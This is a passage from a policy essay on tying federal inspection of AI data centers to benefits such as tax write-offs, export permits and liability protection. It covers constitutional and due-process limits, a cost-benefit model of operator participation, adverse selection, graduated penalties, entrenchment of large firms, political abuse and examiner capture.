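Running a data center today looks more like selling raisins than selling pesticides, because a company needs no federal license to use the land, chips and power it buys. If Congress banned large clusters and then licensed only operators that gave up their trade secrets, operators could argue that the government was demanding those secrets in exchange for letting them make ordinary use of their own property.

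The government would argue that a large cluster, like a pesticide, is hazardous. Verdict's *Raisins, Regulations, and Politics in the Supreme Court* (2015) notes that Roberts distinguished *Horne* from earlier cases on the ground that those cases involved permission for otherwise hazardous activities. Congress could record evidence that clusters above some size can train dangerous models or hold weights that thieves could misuse. But the Court in *Monsanto* also relied on pesticides' long history of regulation, which data centers lack.

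Courts would probably accept a license requirement for the very largest AI clusters if the evidence of danger was good and examiners kept operators' secrets confidential. They would be less likely to accept one for every company that hosts websites. The history of inspection matters less for a license than for warrantless searches, because the license would give operators notice of the terms.

Optional benefits avoid much of this argument. In 1904 the Supreme Court held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, so a chip export authorization is more like Monsanto's registration. Protection from lawsuits also adds to what the operator had before. A faster tax write-off is optional too, but Congress may not require political agreement in exchange for one. In 1958 the Court ruled that California could not make veterans sign a loyalty oath to get a tax exemption.

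Electricity is harder to classify. Priority access to power is a benefit, but basic service usually comes from a monopoly utility with a duty to serve. Withholding all power until an operator accepted examiners would be much closer to a ban.

### What an agency may add on its own

An agency cannot lawfully impose a condition without authority from Congress, even if Congress could impose that condition itself. Since 2024, federal courts have interpreted regulatory statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. They also require clear authorization from Congress for measures of great economic or political importance. An agency that used an old permitting law to place examiners in most of the country's AI data centers could expect to lose on both grounds.

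Existing export law supports some inspection conditions better than others. The Commerce Department may impose conditions on licenses to protect national security, so it can readily justify checking where exported chips are and who uses them. It would have a weaker case for making the same license depend on inspections of an American company's domestic research. The law also bans fees for processing license applications, which is one reason lawyers questioned President Trump's plan to take a share of chip sales.

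Congress could settle these disputes by writing the inspection condition into the law. It would need to state which dangers examiners may investigate, which records they may see and which agencies may receive them. If one agency examined data centers and another granted the benefit, the second would also need authority to rely on the first one's findings. Otherwise an operator could argue that the second agency had considered something Congress never told it to consider.

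### Fair procedure before withdrawal

The Fifth Amendment also requires due process before the government takes away property. A benefit counts as property if the law entitles its holder to keep it as long as the holder meets stated terms. If officials may revoke the benefit for any reason, the holder usually has no property right in it. Congress would have to choose between leaving officials free to revoke the benefit and giving operators enough security to make it worth having.

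When someone has an entitlement, courts decide what procedures the government must follow by weighing the holder's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's need to act. They do not always require a hearing before the government acts. In 1988 the Supreme Court let the FDIC suspend an indicted bank president immediately, because the law gave him a prompt hearing afterward. A compute supervisor could halt a suspected theft of model weights at once and hear the operator's objections within days.

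Ordinary licensing law requires agencies to give written notice and a chance to comply before they withdraw a license, except when the violation is willful or public safety requires speed. Congress exempted export licensing from most of these rules and from much of the usual court review. The Commerce Department can therefore withdraw an export authorization quickly, which would make the authorization less valuable to an operator deciding whether to build a $30 billion data center.

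Before ending a bank's deposit insurance, the FDIC must generally give the bank notice, time to fix the problem and a hearing. If the insurance does end, existing deposits remain covered for between six months and two years, which protects the bank's customers. A data center's customers may have done nothing wrong, so they would need similar time to move their work elsewhere if the operator's loss of a benefit could affect their service.

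### When an operator would accept

A lawful offer can still be a bad deal. An operator that cares about profit would join a voluntary program if

B > C + pS + K

- B is the yearly value of the benefit, compared with what the operator would have without joining.
- C is the yearly cost of compliance, including staff, record-keeping and any fees.
- p is the chance each year that examiners find something that leads to a sanction, and S is what the sanction would cost. Only sanctions that the operator would avoid by staying out count.
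- K is the value of the secrecy it loses, including the risk that an examiner leaks its plans or a spy steals them from the agency.

Suppose Congress reserved the immediate tax write-off for inspected operators. On the earlier figures, the write-off would be worth about $940 million to a company with 500,000 chips costing $30 billion. If the company replaces its chips every five years, the benefit averages $188 million a year. A small company with 10,000 similar chips would gain about $3.8 million a year.

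In this illustration, compliance costs any operator $5 million a year plus $90 per chip. The large company then pays $50 million and the small one $5.9 million. Each has a 2 percent chance of a sanction, which would cost the large company $500 million and the small one $10 million.

| Millions of dollars a year | Large cloud company | Small cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit (B) | 188.0 | 3.8 |
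| Compliance (C) | 50.0 | 5.9 |
| Expected sanctions (pS) | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| Secrecy lost (K) | 20.0 | 0.4 |
| Net gain | +108.0 | −2.7 |

The large company would join and the small one would not, because both pay the same fixed cost of $5 million regardless of how many chips they have. Under these assumptions, an operator needs about 22,000 chips to break even.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that compliance would cost developers only a small fraction of what they spend on a frontier model. The large company in the example fits that description, with compliance costs below 1 percent of its yearly spending on chips. The small company's compliance costs are nearly 5 percent of its yearly chip spending.

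Belfield also describes a way to reduce the loss of secrecy. An auditor would send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, not what the customer's code or data contained. An operator might accept such checks for a much smaller benefit than it would want for opening its files, though they would leave many of a supervisor's questions unanswered.

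The secrecy term is probably the hardest to estimate, and companies have reason to exaggerate it. It also depends on how well the government protects the information it collects. An operator that trusted its examiners to keep a customer list safe would accept a smaller benefit than one that expected a foreign intelligence service to steal the list from them.

### Why the riskiest operators may stay out

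Now suppose the large company knows that its security is poor. Its benefit and compliance costs are the same, but it puts the chance of a $500 million sanction at 30 percent instead of 2 percent. Its expected sanctions rise to $150 million and its total costs to $220 million, so it declines to join. A company with these costs and this benefit would join only if it put the chance of a sanction below about 24 percent, so the program would enroll careful companies but not this one, which most needs an examiner.

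Some benefits appeal most to the riskiest firms. Kansas ran a voluntary deposit-insurance system from 1909 to 1929, and the economists David Wheelock and Subal Kumbhakar found evidence that riskier banks were more likely to join. Insurance is worth more to a bank that is more likely to fail. Broad protection from lawsuits would likewise appeal most to AI companies that expect to cause harm. This protection would bring them under supervision but also give them less reason to be careful.

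A tax write-off or an export permit does not become more valuable as an operator becomes more dangerous, so it does less to attract dangerous operators. Congress could make those operators more likely to join by reducing penalties for problems they report themselves. If prompt reporting cut the expected sanctions in the example from $150 million to $45 million, the careless company would join. Examiners would have to keep operators from using the lower penalties as an excuse for repeated violations.

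Even generous terms would not attract someone building a cluster for a criminal purpose, or a company whose main advantage was that nobody looked closely at its customers. Such operators have a high p and a high K, and raising B enough to attract them would give everyone else far more than they need to join. A voluntary program therefore needs at least some compulsory reporting to show who has stayed outside it.

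### Penalties that officials would use

After joining, an operator still has to decide whether to follow the rules. Suppose it could earn $200 million by hiding a large training run, and examiners have a 25 percent chance of finding it. The operator would weigh that gain against the cost of the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery and by the chance that officials impose it.

Closing a one-gigawatt data center for three months would cost the operator about $3.3 billion in revenue. It would also interrupt service to thousands of customers, so the operator might put the chance that officials would do it at only 10 percent. The expected cost is then about $83 million, which is too little to deter the violation. Making the operator repay the $940 million value of its tax write-off would be a smaller penalty, but officials could impose it without turning off any machines. If the chance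 that they would is 90 percent, the expected cost is about $212 million, which is enough to deter the violation.

Losing the benefit has to be worse for an operator than complying, but it must not ruin the operator or its customers. Officials also need smaller penalties for smaller problems. They might begin with a deadline and a fine, then pause new chip approvals, and cancel existing approvals only after repeated or deliberate violations. Bank supervisors got most of their intermediate sanctions a century after they got the power to close banks, but a compute law could include such sanctions from the start.

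The main candidates differ a good deal on these points.

| Benefit | Who controls it | Does it continue? | Can officials withdraw it in steps? | Does it add to the supervised risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank privileges | Federal banking agencies, with states also granting charters | Yes, while the bank operates | Only partly, so fines and orders do most of the work | Yes, deposit insurance encourages risk-taking |
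| Chip export authorizations | The Commerce Department | With each new shipment | Yes, by limiting or delaying later shipments | Somewhat, by putting more computing power abroad |
| Grid priority | Mostly utilities, grid operators and states | Mainly while the operator expands or power is short | Yes, by moving the operator down the line | Somewhat, by making large clusters possible sooner |
| Liability protection | Congress, with courts applying the terms | Yes, if the law keeps it in force | Yes, if the law limits it by degrees or by type of claim | Yes, unless it covers only reporting |

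Chip export permits come closest to bank privileges in that a single federal authority controls them and operators keep needing more. They are easier to withdraw gradually than deposit insurance, but they do not cover domestic sites. Priority access to the grid would matter to operators that do not need these permits, but federal officials would have to share control of it with many others.

Liability protection is the benefit most like deposit insurance, and it creates the same moral hazard unless it covers only good-faith reports and suspensions. The tax write-off is not a new benefit, but the federal government has more control over it than over the other three and can withdraw it more gradually. It adds to the risk mainly by making chips somewhat cheaper, as Congress already does for every profitable operator.

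A package might work better than a single benefit. Congress could offer the write-off to attract domestic operators, export authorizations to bring in foreign sites, and legal protection for reporting to remove the fear that supervision would create new lawsuits. But a package would also give officials several ways to punish the same company, and an operator could not be sure that a dispute over one benefit wouldn't affect the others.

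### Would supervision entrench the largest companies?

The worked example supports this objection. A program that pays a large company $108 million a year and costs a small one money would widen the gap between them. Small operators would have to join at a loss or compete against rivals with a tax advantage. Slow approvals could also widen the gap, as new banks found after 2008.

Congress could reduce the fixed costs. If taxpayers paid for the examiners, as they do for meat inspectors, and small operators filed simpler records, the $5 million might fall to $2 million. The small company in the example would then gain about $0.3 million a year by joining. Bank examiners already make this type of adjustment, generally visiting a healthy bank with less than $3 billion of assets every 18 months instead of every 12.

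Exempting small operators from inspection while letting them keep the write-off would be simpler. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each running at 40 percent of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. That is slow enough to make a secret frontier training run on a single such cluster unattractive. But an exemption would give customers a reason to split their work among several small operators, so even exempt companies should probably report very large jobs. The size threshold for the exemption would also need regular review as chips became faster.

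None of these adjustments helps much when the benefit is priority for scarce power or chips, because a small operator that loses its place in the queue may not have the money to wait. The entrenchment objection is much weaker against a tax write-off.

### Could officials use the benefit to punish opponents?

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) is a warning from financial supervision. The NRA alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. According to the complaint, the regulator told one insurer that she would be less interested in pursuing its other violations if it cooperated. The Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment.

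A compute supervisor would have similar opportunities. An official could slow a company's export approvals because its chief executive had criticized the president or because its customers included a political opponent. Wide discretion would make the real reason hard to prove, especially if the examination files were secret.

Congress could let examiners ask any question reasonably related to chips, security, customers or workloads, but allow officials to withdraw a benefit only for reasons listed in the law. Officials would have to state the reason in writing, and an independent judge could review any secret evidence in private. Fixed-term approvals and deadlines for decisions would make it harder for officials to punish a company by not answering its application.

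A closed list of violations might omit a danger that nobody had foreseen, although Congress could allow a short emergency suspension for such cases. A court remedy would not help an operator that was afraid to sue because it had five other applications waiting. Banks may appeal their examiners' findings but almost never do. Giving the decision to a commission with members from both parties might help, but less than it once would have, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump dismiss members of several independent commissions while they challenged their removal.

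Critics could reasonably conclude that an administration that ignores its own rules can't be trusted with any valuable benefit. This is a strong argument for keeping the program narrow and making benefits follow automatically from a valid certificate. It is a weaker argument against inspection itself, because officials who want to punish an AI company can already use export controls, government contracts and antitrust investigations.

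### Would supervisors side with the operators?

Examiners who spend years at one company may come to see its problems as its managers do, and some will hope to work there. This danger is serious in AI because companies can pay far more than the government. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills lists precautions from banking and nuclear power. Agencies can move examiners to a different company at least every five years, make them wait before taking a job with a company they supervised, and have outsiders review their work.

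Wills also favors examinations that compare how several companies handle the same issue. A team that studied customer checks at six operators might notice that one of them rarely turned anyone away, while an examiner who knew only that operator might think this was normal. A drawback of rotating examiners is that they may need several years to understand a company's systems well enough to recognize a disguised training run.

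Tying supervision to a benefit gives the supervisor another reason to be lenient. The agency that awards the benefit will want companies to join, since a program without participants looks like a failure. From 1954 to 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated commercial nuclear power. Critics thought it neglected safety, and Congress gave the regulatory work to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commerce Department has a similar conflict, because it helps American companies sell chips abroad while also controlling their exports.

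Congress could put the examiners in an agency with no role in promoting AI or awarding the benefit. The Government Accountability Office, which has reviewed how the OCC guards against capture, could read a sample of the examination files each year and report on them without revealing company secrets. If operators owed fees whether or not they joined, the examiners' funding would not depend on keeping them in the program. But as long as the program was voluntary, any operator could threaten to leave, and its examiners would know that being strict might end their access.
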